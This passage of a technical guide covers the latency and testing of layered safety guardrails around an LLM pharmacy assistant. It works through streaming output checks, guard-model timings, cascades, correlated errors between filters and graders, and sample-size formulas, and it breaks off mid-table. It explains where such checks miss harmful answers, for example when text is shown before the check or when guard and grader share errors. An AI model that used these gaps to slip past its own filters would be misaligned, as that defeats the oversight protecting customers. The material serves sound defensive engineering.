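Holding an answer until every check has finished protects the customer but makes her wait. Engineers measure the extra compute each layer uses, which the pharmacy pays for, and two kinds of delay. Time to first token matters to the customer only if the software shows her the text as the model generates it. Total time is how long she waits for the complete, checked answer. Averages hide the slowest requests, so engineers also record the 99th percentile, the time that only the slowest 1% of requests exceed.

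A check can increase compute far more than it increases delay. Checking an answer by repeated sampling takes five to ten times as much compute as writing it once, according to *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026). But in a timing test on 100 questions in *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (2025), the extra answers added only about 40% to the time. This is presumably because a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most language models, can write several answers at the same time.

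### A delay budget for one answer

Suppose a customer asks for general advice on taking Veltadol and the model writes 400 tokens. In this made-up example, the input filter takes 65 milliseconds (ms) and retrieval takes 80 ms. The model takes 500 ms to produce its first token and another 4 seconds to write the rest, at 100 tokens a second. The output filter then takes 150 ms and the fact check 600 ms.

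Without any layers, text appears after 0.5 seconds and the answer is complete after 4.5. If every layer runs in series and the software shows nothing until the end, the total is:

65 + 80 + 500 + 4,000 + 150 + 600 = 5,395 ms

The total time rises by only a fifth, but the customer waits almost eleven times as long to see anything. The layers account for 0.9 seconds of that extra wait. During the other 4 seconds, the model is writing text that she can't see yet. Faster checks would therefore help much less than releasing text earlier.

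| Arrangement | First visible text | Last visible text | All checks finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| No layers | 0.5 s | 4.5 s | – |
| All layers in series | 5.4 s | 5.4 s | 5.4 s |
| Checks side by side where possible | 5.2 s | 5.2 s | 5.2 s |
| The same, but releasing text in checked pieces of 50 tokens | 1.2 s | 4.7 s | 5.2 s |
| The same, but showing text before any output check | 0.6 s | 4.6 s | 5.2 s |

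In the last two rows, the fact check finishes after the customer has the whole answer.

### Running checks side by side

The input filter and retrieval both need only the customer's question, so they can run at the same time. The output filter and the fact check can also run together once the answer is complete. The customer then waits only for the slower step in each pair, which saves 65 ms in the first pair and 150 ms in the second.

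The drawback is that the search is wasted if the filter rejects the request after the search has started. Searching the pharmacy's leaflets takes little computation and changes nothing, so the waste is acceptable. An assistant that can place orders or send messages has to wait for the filter before it acts.

The software can also start the model before the input filter has finished and discard the answer if the filter flags the request. This saves no time in this budget, because the filter finishes before retrieval does. But a filter that takes half a second would still finish before the model's first token at 0.58 seconds, so the customer wouldn't notice it. The pharmacy would pay for some tokens that nobody sees, and the software would have to hold the text until the filter finishes.

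Checks that share a GPU slow each other down. Rathmayr and colleagues ran two hallucination detectors at once, and the pair took 1.33 times as long as the slower one alone. If the pharmacy's output checks slowed each other down that much, they would take about 800 ms together, longer than the 750 ms they take one after the other. A short safety filter would probably cause less slowdown, but the pharmacy should time the two checks together before assuming that this is faster.

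Parallel checks also make slow responses more common, because the software has to wait for all of them. If four checks run together and each is independently slow on 1% of requests, about 3.9% of requests have at least one slow check (1 − 0.99⁴).

### Checking the answer in pieces

NVIDIA's toolkit for placing checks around a model, NeMo Guardrails, has settings for most of these choices. According to NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer*, the toolkit normally holds an answer until the output check has passed all of it. In streaming mode it checks the answer in pieces, and the sample configuration has three main settings:

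- `chunk_size: 200` sets the number of tokens in a piece.
- `context_size: 50` adds the 50 tokens before each piece, so that the filter can catch a violation that crosses the boundary.
- `stream_first: True` shows tokens to the user at once and checks them afterwards.

NVIDIA suggests pieces of 200 to 256 tokens for checks that need more context, such as hallucination detection. Pieces of 128 tokens reduce the delay, but the filter may miss violations spread over several pieces. The table shows how different sizes fit the pharmacy's delay budget, leaving out the fact check. It assumes the software holds each piece until the filter has passed it, and the filter checks one piece at a time, taking 150 ms for each.

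| Tokens per piece | Filter calls | First visible text | Last visible text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 0.8 s | 6.7 s |
| 50 | 8 | 1.2 s | 4.7 s |
| 200 | 2 | 2.7 s | 4.7 s |
| 400 (the whole answer) | 1 | 4.7 s | 4.7 s |

With 10-token pieces the last text arrives two seconds later, because the model writes a piece in 100 ms and the filter needs 150 ms to check it. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) expresses this condition as a ratio for filters that make a decision after every token:

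ρ = filter time per decision / model time per token

If ρ is below 1, the verdict arrives before the next token. Otherwise, text comes out at about the speed of the filter. The same rule works for longer pieces if the denominator is the time the model takes to write one piece. For 50-token pieces, ρ is 150/500, or 0.3, so the filter keeps up. If the pharmacy switched to a model that wrote 500 tokens a second, ρ would be 1.5 and the filter would slow the text down.

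Checking an answer in smaller pieces also takes more compute. If a filter checks a 400-token answer every 50 tokens and processes the whole answer so far each time, it handles 1,800 tokens over the eight checks instead of 400. If it processes only each new piece and the 50 tokens before it, it handles 750, but it may miss a danger that becomes clear only from sentences far apart.

#### Showing text before the check

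NVIDIA's sample configuration turns `stream_first` on, so at 100 tokens a second the customer would see two seconds of text before the first check started. As with Azure's asynchronous setting, a block may come after the customer has seen unsafe text. NVIDIA warns of this, but says in the same article that checking in pieces keeps unsafe content from users, which can be true only with `stream_first` off. An engineer who copies the sample gets the fastest first text but loses a filter that holds unsafe text back.

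#### Filters that judge unfinished answers

A filter can also check an answer one sentence at a time. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard model that checks the whole answer so far each time a sentence ends. It does this while the served model writes the next sentence, and the user sees only sentences that have passed. Averaged over five tests, it caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences. It also wrongly flagged 7.4% of safe answers at some point, which would be far too many for the pharmacy if the rate were the same for ordinary customers.

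The chance of a false flag grows with the number of pieces checked, as it does with the number of claims in a fact check. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces, independently of one another, it stops 7.7% of harmless answers with eight pieces. A good score on complete answers therefore doesn't show that a filter is ready for streaming. On the SentGuard team's test set, StreamSafe, the guard model Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 95.3% on complete answers. When Yu and colleagues gave it the same kind of answers sentence by sentence, it flagged 45% of the safe ones at some point. A version of Qwen3Guard built for streaming flagged 12.6%, and SentGuard, which was trained on partial answers like these, did better still. The pharmacy has to test its filter on unfinished answers and may need a different threshold for them.

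### Why fact checks suit streaming less well

The results within two sentences suggest that harmful content often appears early, and software can stop the answer at any point. But a factual error may be in the last sentence, and stopping there leaves the customer with a partial answer.

Later text can also change what a claim means. If one piece ends after "The limit was eight tablets a day" and the next begins "until last month, when the maker lowered it to six", a check of the first piece alone may flag a correct answer. Checking piece by piece can also pass a faulty answer, such as one in which every sentence is correct but the lower limit for kidney disease is left out. That omission can't be detected until the answer is complete.

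Fact checks also have to process the source. If the relevant leaflet passages have 2,000 tokens, checking an answer in eight pieces means processing up to 16,000 source tokens instead of 2,000, unless the checker can reuse its earlier work.

The pharmacy's software can still do part of the fact check while the model writes, by splitting each finished sentence into claims and checking them in the background without acting on the results yet. If the 600 ms budgeted for the fact check covers five claims at 120 ms each, only the last claim remains when the model stops, and the fact check can finish at about 4.7 seconds instead of 5.2. The software still needs a final step to look for missing exceptions and recheck any claim whose meaning a later sentence has changed, which would use up some of the half second saved.

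### How long safety filters take

*Protect* (Avinash, Pareek and Hada, 2025) describes a guard model from the company FutureAGI that writes its label before its explanation. For text, the median time to the label was 65 ms, and the slowest 1% of requests took more than 77 ms. The median time to the end of the explanation was 653 ms. Software can act on the label straight away and send the explanation to a log. Avinash and colleagues don't say what hardware they used to measure these times.

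They do name it for a comparison of three guards on a single NVIDIA H100, a powerful data-centre GPU, with each guard limited to two output tokens:

| Guard | Median | 99th percentile | Slowest request |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 22 ms | 51 ms | 110 ms |
| Protect | 26 ms | 70 ms | 89 ms |
| Llama Guard 4 | 28 ms | 61 ms | 138 ms |

Avinash and colleagues point to Protect's lower maximum delay as evidence of steady performance, but Protect also had the highest 99th percentile. The maximum depends on one request out of 1,024, so the percentile is a better basis for choosing a guard.

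The delay matters more for an agent, a model that completes a task in several steps by calling tools, because a guard may have to check every step. *Safety Sentry* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) timed two guards on an NVIDIA A40, an older and slower GPU. The agent, GPT-5.5, took 3.75 seconds per step. Llama Guard 3, which wrote only a verdict, added 0.15 seconds, or 4%. The team's own guard, which reasons and explains its decision, added 1.57 seconds, or 42%. The tasks averaged about five and a half steps and took the agent about 21 seconds, to which Llama Guard 3 added roughly 0.8 seconds and the team's guard roughly 8.7.

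Moving data to the filter can take longer than running it. *COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) reports that a small guard model ran in 21.8 ms on a Huawei AI chip, but sending a request to the chip took another 28.8 ms, even within the same system. The pharmacy may rent its filter and its model from different companies, so it should time the complete call from its own servers.

### The price of a guard that reasons

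*Safety Through Reasoning* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien, 2025) measured how much delay a guard's written reasoning adds, using eight NVIDIA A100 GPUs, which are older than the H100. According to *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026), unrestricted reasoning added 170.7% to the guard's own delay (not to that of the whole answer), and reasoning limited to one sentence added 34.9%. At those rates, the 65 ms input filter in the budget would take about 176 ms with unrestricted reasoning or 88 ms with one-sentence reasoning.

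ARBITER, a guard built by Islam and colleagues, writes an argument that the request is harmless, another that it is harmful, and then a comparison of the two. They report that it takes 0.664 seconds per request on an H100, compared with 0.067 for a guard without reasoning. Their later paper, *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), gives the same 0.664 seconds as the average per request in batches of 50, so a whole batch took about 33 seconds. A request processed alone took 9.8 seconds. An engineer who put 0.66 seconds in the delay budget would underestimate the customer's wait for such a request by a factor of about 15.

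#### Reasoning in hidden states

Several teams in 2026 tried to keep the benefits of reasoning without making the model write it out. In the later paper, Islam and colleagues built a guard called LR-Guard, which adds 32 special tokens after the request: 8 for the harmless reading, 8 for the harmful one and 16 for the comparison. The model processes all of them in one pass, without generating text between them. In training, the team rewards the guard when its activations at these tokens resemble ARBITER's during the same stage of ARBITER's written reasoning. The team also trains a separate add-on that turns the activations back into words when a reviewer wants an explanation.

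| Guard and output | One request alone, on an H100 |
|---|---|
| ARBITER, verdict and the phrases it relied on | 9.8 s |
| LR-Guard, verdict only | 0.07 s |
| LR-Guard, verdict and phrases | 0.5 s |
| LR-Guard, verdict, phrases and reconstructed reasoning | 2.8 s |

LR-Guard's F1 stayed within 1.5 percentage points of ARBITER's on every test, so the shortcut lost little accuracy. LR-Guard's speed-up looks large partly because ARBITER was slow. Islam and colleagues list three similar designs that were roughly 9 to 13 times faster than their written-out versions, with times from 38 to 748 ms on different hardware and batch sizes.

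The accuracy gain from reasoning is less certain. When Islam and colleagues trained guards in the standard way, the ones that reasoned scored lower than the ones that didn't on new examples from all three training datasets. ARBITER scored 0.9 to 3.2 points higher than the guards without reasoning, but only with a training method that gives the final label more weight. A company should compare a reasoning guard with a plain one on its own traffic before accepting the delay. If the reasoning helps, the pharmacy could use it only for escalated requests, or run a half-second guard while the model prepares its first token.

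### How long retrieval and fact checks take

The delay from retrieval depends on the size of the collection, the type of index and where it runs, so published timings are hard to compare. *SBASH* (2025) tested retrieval in honeypots, decoy computers that defenders use to attract and study hackers. Retrieval raised the average response time of all three models tested. A larger Gemma model answered faster than a smaller one because it wrote shorter responses. If the pharmacy's model writes 100 tokens a second, cutting its answer from 400 tokens to 340 would save as much time as removing the fact check.

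Chen's COGNIT-Guard times keyword searches for similar texts, its closest measurement to leaflet retrieval. Each search of what appears to be a few thousand short texts took roughly 20 to 30 ms on an ordinary processor. A few hundred leaflets, split into chunks, make a collection of similar size, so the 80 ms in the budget looks realistic for a simple search, with some time left to compute an embedding of the question. A slow reranker or a second search could exceed it. The model also has to process the retrieved passages before it can write, so the pharmacy should measure the time to first token with the passages included.

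There are better measurements of the delay that fact checkers add. Rathmayr and colleagues timed several on 2,700 answers from RAGTruth, including LettuceDetect, a small model that marks unsupported words, and their own method, the Grounding Probe. The Grounding Probe runs the source, the question and the answer through a separate open model and applies a probe to that model's activations. It needs only the text, so unlike a probe on the served model, it also works when the served model is rented. But the pharmacy would have to run the open model on its own GPU or a rented one.

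AUROC in the table is the chance that a checker gives a randomly chosen hallucinated answer a higher risk score than a sound one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Checker | Time per answer | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect, small version | 53 ms | 0.840 |
| LettuceDetect, large version | 81 ms | 0.864 |
| Grounding Probe, 3-billion-parameter model | 60 ms | 0.879 |
| Grounding Probe, 14-billion-parameter model | 198 ms | 0.894 |
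| Large LettuceDetect and 3-billion probe together | about 108 ms | 0.915 |
| Large LettuceDetect and 14-billion probe together | about 263 ms | 0.924 |

The times are for an A100, and those for the pairs include the slowdown from running both at once. The faster pair gets most of the slower pair's accuracy in less than half the time. MiniCheck took 131 ms on a much older GPU and scored only 0.663. LettuceDetect and the probe were both trained on RAGTruth's training examples, which gave them an advantage on this test. For the two models that hallucinated in only about 10% of their answers, the probe's F1 fell to about 40% at its standard threshold.

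These checkers score a complete answer in one pass. Checking claims one by one takes longer. Eight claims at 81 ms each would take about 650 ms, slightly more than the 600 ms in the budget. A GPU can shorten the wait by processing the claims as a batch, though it still has to check every claim.

Providers can check even faster by using the served model's own activations. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) found that scoring them during generation added at most 0.6% to the response time on an A100, or about 27 ms on a 4.5-second answer. The detector in *CausalGaze* (2026) took 1.7 ms, but the test input had only 38 tokens. Neither time includes a comparison with the pharmacy's leaflets.

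### Cascades, caches and logs

A cascade saves compute, but it can make the slowest requests slower. In Chen's test of COGNIT-Guard, an ordinary processor did the first check in 38.9 ms and settled 123 of 130 requests. The other seven were escalated to the larger model on the AI chip and took 89.5 ms each, including the first check. The average was 41.6 ms, compared with about 51 ms if every request had gone straight to the chip, and the chip stayed mostly free. But the escalated requests took longer than they would have without the cascade. If a cascade escalates more than 1% of traffic, the slowest 1% will usually consist of escalated requests. These are the uncertain cases, and many come from honest people with awkward questions.

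A cache stores a result so that the software doesn't have to compute it again. The safest results to cache are those that are the same for every customer, such as the guard's processed instructions or the embeddings of the leaflets. In one of Chen's tests, looking up a stored result took 0.6 ms, compared with 45.8 ms to compute it.

Storing verdicts and answers carries more risk. If the limit for Veltadol drops from eight tablets to six, a stored answer may still give eight after the pharmacy has replaced the leaflet. The pharmacy should store the leaflet and policy versions with each result and discard the result when either changes. It should reuse an answer only for an identical question, because a question about an adult and one about a child may have similar embeddings. For a short follow-up question, the earlier messages must match too. The pharmacy should keep answers that contain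 personal details out of any shared cache.

With logging, the software sends the answer, stores a copy and has a slower judge or a pharmacist review it later. This adds no delay and can reveal a recurring error, such as a leaflet that the software split in the wrong place. It doesn't protect the customer who received the first bad answer, and the log contains health questions that the pharmacy must keep secure. Logging suits low-risk answers and samples of answers that have already passed the live checks.

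### Which layers are cheap

For the pharmacy, the input filter adds almost no delay if it writes only a short label and runs at the same time as retrieval. Searching a few hundred leaflets also adds little delay if the pharmacy keeps the passages short and doesn't add several rounds of searching. Without streaming, the output filter itself adds only 150 ms. With streaming, it adds little to the total time as long as it checks each piece faster than the model writes the next one and rarely flags harmless partial answers.

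The fact check's delay is the hardest to hide because most of the check can't run until the model has written the last token. How much this delay matters depends on the length of the answer. If the pharmacy limits an answer about doses to 60 tokens, the model finishes writing it after about 1.2 seconds, and both output checks finish by 1.8 seconds. The customer can wait that long for a checked dose, so the software can hold the whole answer until then. For 400 tokens of general advice, the software can start releasing checked pieces after 1.2 seconds and hold back any sentence that contains a dose until the fact check has finished.

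## Testing whether the whole pipeline helps

The pharmacy now has test results for each layer, such as the recall of its safety filter or the accuracy of its fact check. It can't calculate from these results how many bad answers reach its customers, because each layer can change how the others behave. For example, guard models changed some of their verdicts when She et al. added retrieved passages to the request. The pharmacy therefore has to test the pipeline as a whole.

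### Running the same requests with each layer on and off

The basic experiment is to send the same requests through the pipeline several times, with different layers switched off each time. The test set needs harmful requests, acceptable requests that resemble them, and ordinary questions about the leaflets. Live traffic contains too few harmful requests. If they make up 0.1% of traffic, the pharmacy would have to collect 200,000 requests to get 200 harmful ones.

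For every request, the team records the response time and whether the customer got a harmful answer, a false answer or a wrong refusal. Counting only one of these can make a bad change look good. Suppose the pipeline answers 950 of 1,000 legitimate questions and gets 19 wrong, an error rate of 2%. With a stricter fact check, it answers 700 and gets 7 wrong. The error rate falls to 1%, but 250 more questions go unanswered.

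Turning an input filter, retrieval, an output filter and a fact check on or off gives 16 combinations. The pharmacy can test them all with only two sets of answers, one written with retrieval and one without. It can store these answers, run the filters and the fact check, and work out what each combination would have sent. With retrieval off, the fact check has to fetch the leaflet passages itself. Reusing the stored answers also removes some chance variation, since a model may answer the same question differently each time. A pipeline that rewrites failed answers needs extra runs because rewriting produces new text. The team also has to measure the delay on the running system.

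In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) used stored answers in this way to test Jev, a decision model, as a filter around a very small language model. They used 720 prompts labelled harmful and 250 safe prompts that resemble harmful ones. One arrangement blocked every prompt that scored above a single threshold. Another blocked prompts that scored 0.9 or more, passed those below 0.3, and had Jev check the answers to the rest.

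| Arrangement | Harmful prompts answered | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 73.2% | 1.2% |
| Input filter, threshold 0.5 | 2.4% | 10.8% |
| Input filter, threshold 0.765 | 4.6% | 4.0% |
| Two thresholds, without the output check | 6.5% | 1.6% |
| Two thresholds, with the output check | 5.6% | 4.0% |

The input filter made by far the largest difference. The output check stopped only 13 answers, seven to harmful prompts and six to safe ones. A single filter with a higher threshold refused as few safe prompts as the two stages in the last row, and it let fewer harmful prompts through. So the drop in wrong refusals from the second row to the last doesn't show that two stages are better. Engineers should tune each arrangement, then compare them at the same rate of wrong refusals.

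Tuning also needs separate test data. Cognetti and Krishnamachari chose thresholds on 60% of the prompts so that the filter refused no more than 10% of the safe ones. On the remaining 40%, the filter refused 14% of the safe prompts, and the two-stage arrangement had no advantage.

The researchers' count of harmful answers is too high because it includes every answer to a harmful prompt that didn't look like a refusal. One of the researchers read 40 such answers from the unguarded model and found that 34 were harmful. The test didn't include retrieval, and the researchers didn't measure delay.

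#### The benefit of a layer depends on the others

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Industrial RAG*, describe an assistant that answers advertisers' questions at the Chinese company Tencent. They tested two search systems with two versions of the same model on 3,000 questions. The table gives the number of answers in which experts found a hallucination, calculated from the published rates:

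| Model | Ordinary search | Improved search |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on example answers | 35 | 14 |
| Also trained with rewards for accurate, safe answers and valid links | 5 | 4 |

The improved search prevented 21 bad answers with the first model and only one with the second. Testing a layer by adding it to a bare model can therefore give a very different result from removing it from a full pipeline. When the pharmacy is deciding whether to keep a layer, it should test removing it from the full pipeline, since the other layers will be running too.

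### Why miss rates don't simply multiply

Suppose the pharmacy runs two checks on each answer, and each misses 10% of the bad ones. If the errors are independent, meaning that a miss by one check doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other, then 10% of 10%, or 1%, of bad answers get past both. If both checks fail on the same answers, 10% get through, and the second check catches none of the bad answers that the first missed.

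Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for the cases in between. If the checks miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the bad cases, and ρ is the correlation between their errors:

share missed by both = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

For two checks that each miss 10%, this is 0.01 + 0.09ρ:

| Correlation ρ | Missed by both | Out of 1,000 bad answers |
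|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 |
| 0.26 | 3.3% | 33 |
| 0.36 | 4.2% | 42 |
| 1 | 10% | 100 |

The two middle values come from an experiment in which Gorbett and colleagues used probes on 15 open models to judge whether claims were true. The correlation averaged 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. Yet pairing models from different families hardly changed the share of false claims that both probes accepted. It fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one kind of probe and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. Accuracy varied so much between models that it affected this share more than family did.

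Gorbett and colleagues paired probes only with other probes, so their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's success in combining a probe with a guard model. But it does mean that buying the second check from a different company doesn't guarantee independent errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard. Random choices would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

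High confidence doesn't protect against shared errors either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) looked at the cases where Jev was most confident and wrong. Language models judging the same cases gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent.

The pharmacy can measure the overlap by running both checks on the same 200 bad answers. Suppose each check misses 20, including seven that both miss. Together they miss 3.5% of the bad answers. The second check misses 10% of all the bad answers, but 35% of those that get past the first. Retrieval and the fact check can also fail together, because both depend on the same leaflets.

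### Grading the pipeline with a similar model

People can't read every answer in a large test, so companies often have a language model grade them. The measured error rate becomes unreliable when the grader resembles the model that guards the pipeline. In the extreme case, where the pharmacy uses the same model, instructions and threshold for both, the grader will approve nearly every answer that the guard let through, and the measured error rate will be close to zero whatever the true rate is.

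A grader that is similar to the guard, but not identical, causes a smaller version of the same error. Kim and colleagues found that a judging model overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. Shared mistakes also distort a test that compares answers with the guard on and off. The grader can detect many of the errors in the answers when the guard is off, but it misses most of those that remain when the guard is on, so the guard looks more useful than it is.

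The pharmacy can correct for a grader's mistakes if it knows how often they happen. If the grader flags a share *m* of the answers, catches a share *r* of the bad ones and wrongly flags a share *f* of the good ones:

true error rate = (*m* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

Suppose the grader flags 5% of all answers and 3% of correct ones. If it catches 80% of errors, the true error rate is 2.6%. But if it catches only 40% of the errors that a similar guard has already missed, the true rate is 5.4%. The grader's score on a public test set may be far too optimistic, so people have to label answers that the finished pipeline would have sent.

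Warne, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A simulation and evaluation flywheel to develop LLM chatbots at scale*, describe how the delivery company DoorDash checks its graders. Each grader answers a single yes-or-no question, such as whether the chatbot followed a policy. Narrow questions like this are easier to judge than overall quality. People label a sample of conversations, and the team compares the grader's answers with these labels, studies the mismatches and revises the grader's instructions until precision and recall are high enough. For harmful content, the pharmacy should also use more than one grader, since safety judges disagree about drugs and suicide.

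Gorbett and colleagues suggest a check that needs no labels. The pharmacy gives the grader two claims of which exactly one must be true, such as "six tablets is more than the daily limit" and "six tablets is not more than the daily limit". A grader that accepts both has made a mistake. If the guard also accepts both, they share at least one error. The check catches only contradictions, so a grader that consistently applies a limit of eight will pass.

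### How many answers to test

Serious errors should be rare, so a small test may not contain any. To compare two arrangements with error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the usual estimate of the number of answers needed for each is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, so if a layer had no effect, the test would give a false positive 5% of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, the chance of detecting a real difference. For a fall from 2% to 1%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 answers in each arm.

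| Fall in the error rate | Answers needed in each arm |
|---|---|
| 10% to 5% | about 430 |
| 2% to 1% | about 2,300 |
| 0.2% to 0.1% | about 23,500 |

These figures assume that each arm gets different requests, as in a live test. When both arms use the same requests, only the answers that change matter, and the test can be smaller. Six changes, all from bad to good, are enough for 5% significance (2 × 0.5⁶ is about 3%). If a filter removes bad answers to 1% of requests, a test with about 800 requests has an 80% chance of finding at least six such changes. Retrieval and rewriting can spoil answers as well as fix them, so testing them takes more requests.

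Sometimes the pharmacy wants to show that an error is very rare. If the true rate is 0.1%, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* answers is 0.999ⁿ, which drops below 5% at about 3,000 answers. So if the team finds no errors in 3,000 answers, it can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. If it finds one error, it needs about 4,700 answers to make the same claim. The answers also have to be reasonably independent, so thirty rewordings of each of 100 questions don't count as 3,000 tests.

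Small tests can support only weak claims. *Beyond Component Strength* (2025) measures hallucinations, wrong refusals and delay together, which is the right set for a retrieval system. But it has only 15 ordinary answerable questions and 10 unusual ones that the system should also answer. A system that got all 15 ordinary questions right could still have a true error rate as high as 18% on such questions.

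### Running a new filter silently

Before letting a new filter block anyone, the pharmacy should run it on live traffic and only record its decisions, as Anthropic did for a month with its classifiers. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* calls this detect mode, in which the service reports what it found, with a confidence level, but takes no action. Google Cloud's *Model Armor v1 API* lists an inspect-only setting for Google's filters, which block by default.

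An engineer has to apply such a setting to the right part of the system. In an AWS policy engine, `LOG_ONLY` can apply to a single policy or to the whole engine. Setting it on the whole engine to test one new rule would also stop every existing policy from blocking, leaving the service unprotected.

Suppose the pharmacy gets 10,000 questions a day and the silent filter flags 50. A pharmacist can review all 50 and count how many were acceptable. Finding the harmful questions the filter missed is much harder. If she reads 3,000 unflagged questions and finds none that are harmful, the rate of harmful questions among those unflagged is probably below 0.1%, but the filter could still be missing nearly ten a day. So the pharmacy also needs the collected set of harmful requests to measure recall.

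A silent trial also can't show how customers react to a refusal. To find out, the pharmacy can switch the filter on for a small, randomly chosen group. It should assign customers, not single messages, so that nobody gets both versions in one conversation. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) reports a similar test of a new way to build an assistant's responses, with about 1,300 users in each group. The share of responses that passed users to a human agent at their request fell from 5.60% to 3.08%, a clear difference. The share of problems that users solved themselves seemed to rise by 5.1 points, but the margin of error ran from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 12, so the trial was too small for this measure even though it was large enough for the first.

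### Wildflare GuardRail, tested in parts

Wildflare GuardRail, the pipeline that Han and colleagues published in 2025, has a safety filter, retrieval and a hallucination check, so it would suit an on-and-off test well. But the team tested each part separately. They found that the input filter performed about as well as OpenAI's moderation service. The table shows the other tests:

| Part | Test | Result |
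|---|---|---|
| Hallucination detector | 1,500 examples from HaluEval | 78% accuracy |
| Retrieval | 50 questions at a time, from shopping and medical collections | Usually found the record that the question came from |
| Link checker | Texts built from product descriptions and article records, some with malicious links | Found all the links; 83% of safety verdicts correct; 1.06 seconds per text |
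| Repair model | 100 records from HaluEval | Fixed 80.7% of hallucinations |

The detector's accuracy combines recall and false positives in one number. If half the examples contained hallucinations, a detector that caught 95% of them and wrongly flagged 39% of the good answers would score 78%. A detector that caught 60% and wrongly flagged 4% would get the same score, but a pharmacy using it would see far fewer false alarms and miss many more hallucinations. HaluEval's errors are also artificial, and detectors can do much worse on natural ones.

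The retrieval test used original questions and reworded versions. Indexing only the key information in each record, such as the question it answers, worked better than indexing the whole record. But the team measured only whether the search found the right record, not whether the model's answers improved.

Han and colleagues report in their summary that the link checker handles malicious links with 100% accuracy, but that figure is only the share of malicious links it found. All the published percentages are multiples of 1/24, which suggests that the test covered only a few dozen links. The checker was much faster than the five language models in the comparison, which took 9 to 35 seconds.

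A checker made by Vectara graded the repairs, so any hallucination it missed counted as fixed. The 80.7% must come from fewer than 100 cases, since it isn't a whole number out of 100, so the margin of error is at least eight percentage points.

Han and colleagues give no result for requests that pass through every layer, and the only delay they report is the link checker's. Multiplying 78% by 80.7% gives about 63%, but this isn't a reliable estimate of the share of hallucinations the pipeline removes, because accuracy isn't recall and the repair model may do better or worse on the errors that the detector finds.

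### Tests of complete pipelines

No published study seems to switch a safety filter, retrieval and a fact check on and off separately in one pipeline while measuring harmful answers, false answers, wrong refusals and delay. Several come close in some respects.

*EduGuard* (2026) tests a programming tutor that retrieves course material, decides how much help to give and then checks its answer against the material. Removing the check nearly doubled the hallucination rate. Removing the step that decides how much help to give made the tutor reveal many more solutions to assignments. Retrieval alone didn't prevent this, because a passage can support an answer that the student shouldn't be given. A stricter fact check reduced hallucinations further but rejected too many acceptable answers. The tutor's policy concerns homework, so the results may not carry over to a filter for dangerous requests.

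*SAFESHIELD* (2026) compares two complete systems with a model that had no retrieval, on 400 questions. The model alone gave the exact answer 5.0% of the time, NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails 65.5% and SAFESHIELD 69.0%. Most of the gain over the bare model probably came from retrieval, which found the right passage every time. The two systems differ by only 14 answers, which could easily be chance. More of SAFESHIELD's answers were also faithful to the source (89.5% against 82.0%), and that difference is less likely to be chance, but we can't tell from this comparison which of SAFESHIELD's layers was responsible.

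#### Removing layers from a music service

The clearest test of separate layers in a live product comes from a music service. Wang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Melo*, describe an assistant at NetEase Cloud Music that builds playlists from requests in ordinary language. It can misunderstand a name, for example by taking "Africa" to mean the continent and not the song by Toto. One layer looks the name up in the catalogue, another tells the model how to weigh what the lookup found, and a third stops weakly supported interpretations before the search begins. The team removed them one at a time and ran every request three times:

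| Layers on | Names misidentified | Median time to understand the request | Median time to plan the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.4% | 7.0 s | 7.9 s |
| Catalogue lookup | 13.4% | 8.3 s | 8.9 s |
| Lookup and weighing rules | 10.8% | 8.9 s | 9.2 s |
| All three | 9.6% | 9.6 s | 9.7 s |

Together, the three layers cut errors by almost half and added about 4.4 seconds, which would be far too long for the pharmacy. The third layer's benefit is uncertain because it lowered the error rate by only 1.2 points, and results with all three layers varied by about two points between runs. The requests came from a set of 298 chosen to include many difficult ones, so the rates don't describe ordinary traffic.

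NetEase also ran a month-long live test with about a million users. Those with access to the new playlist product came back more often, but Wang and colleagues don't credit the layers with this gain, because the users had received a whole new product.

#### Before-and-after results from companies

Other companies have measured their own systems by comparing an old service with a new one, usually after changing several things at once. *Path to high-quality LLM-based Dasher support automation* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes DoorDash's assistant for delivery drivers, which retrieves help articles and checks each answer for unsupported claims and policy violations. Warne and colleagues later reorganised the information that DoorDash's support chatbot receives. Yelp's *The Evolution of Support* (2026) describes a chatbot that uses retrieval and safety checks and verifies that every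 link comes from a retrieved article. Li and colleagues tested Tencent's new search and model together on live traffic for two weeks.

| Service | Reported change | What changed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorDash, 2024 | Hallucinations down 90%, severe compliance problems down 99% | New answer checks, with human agents as a fallback | Described as a drawback, without figures |
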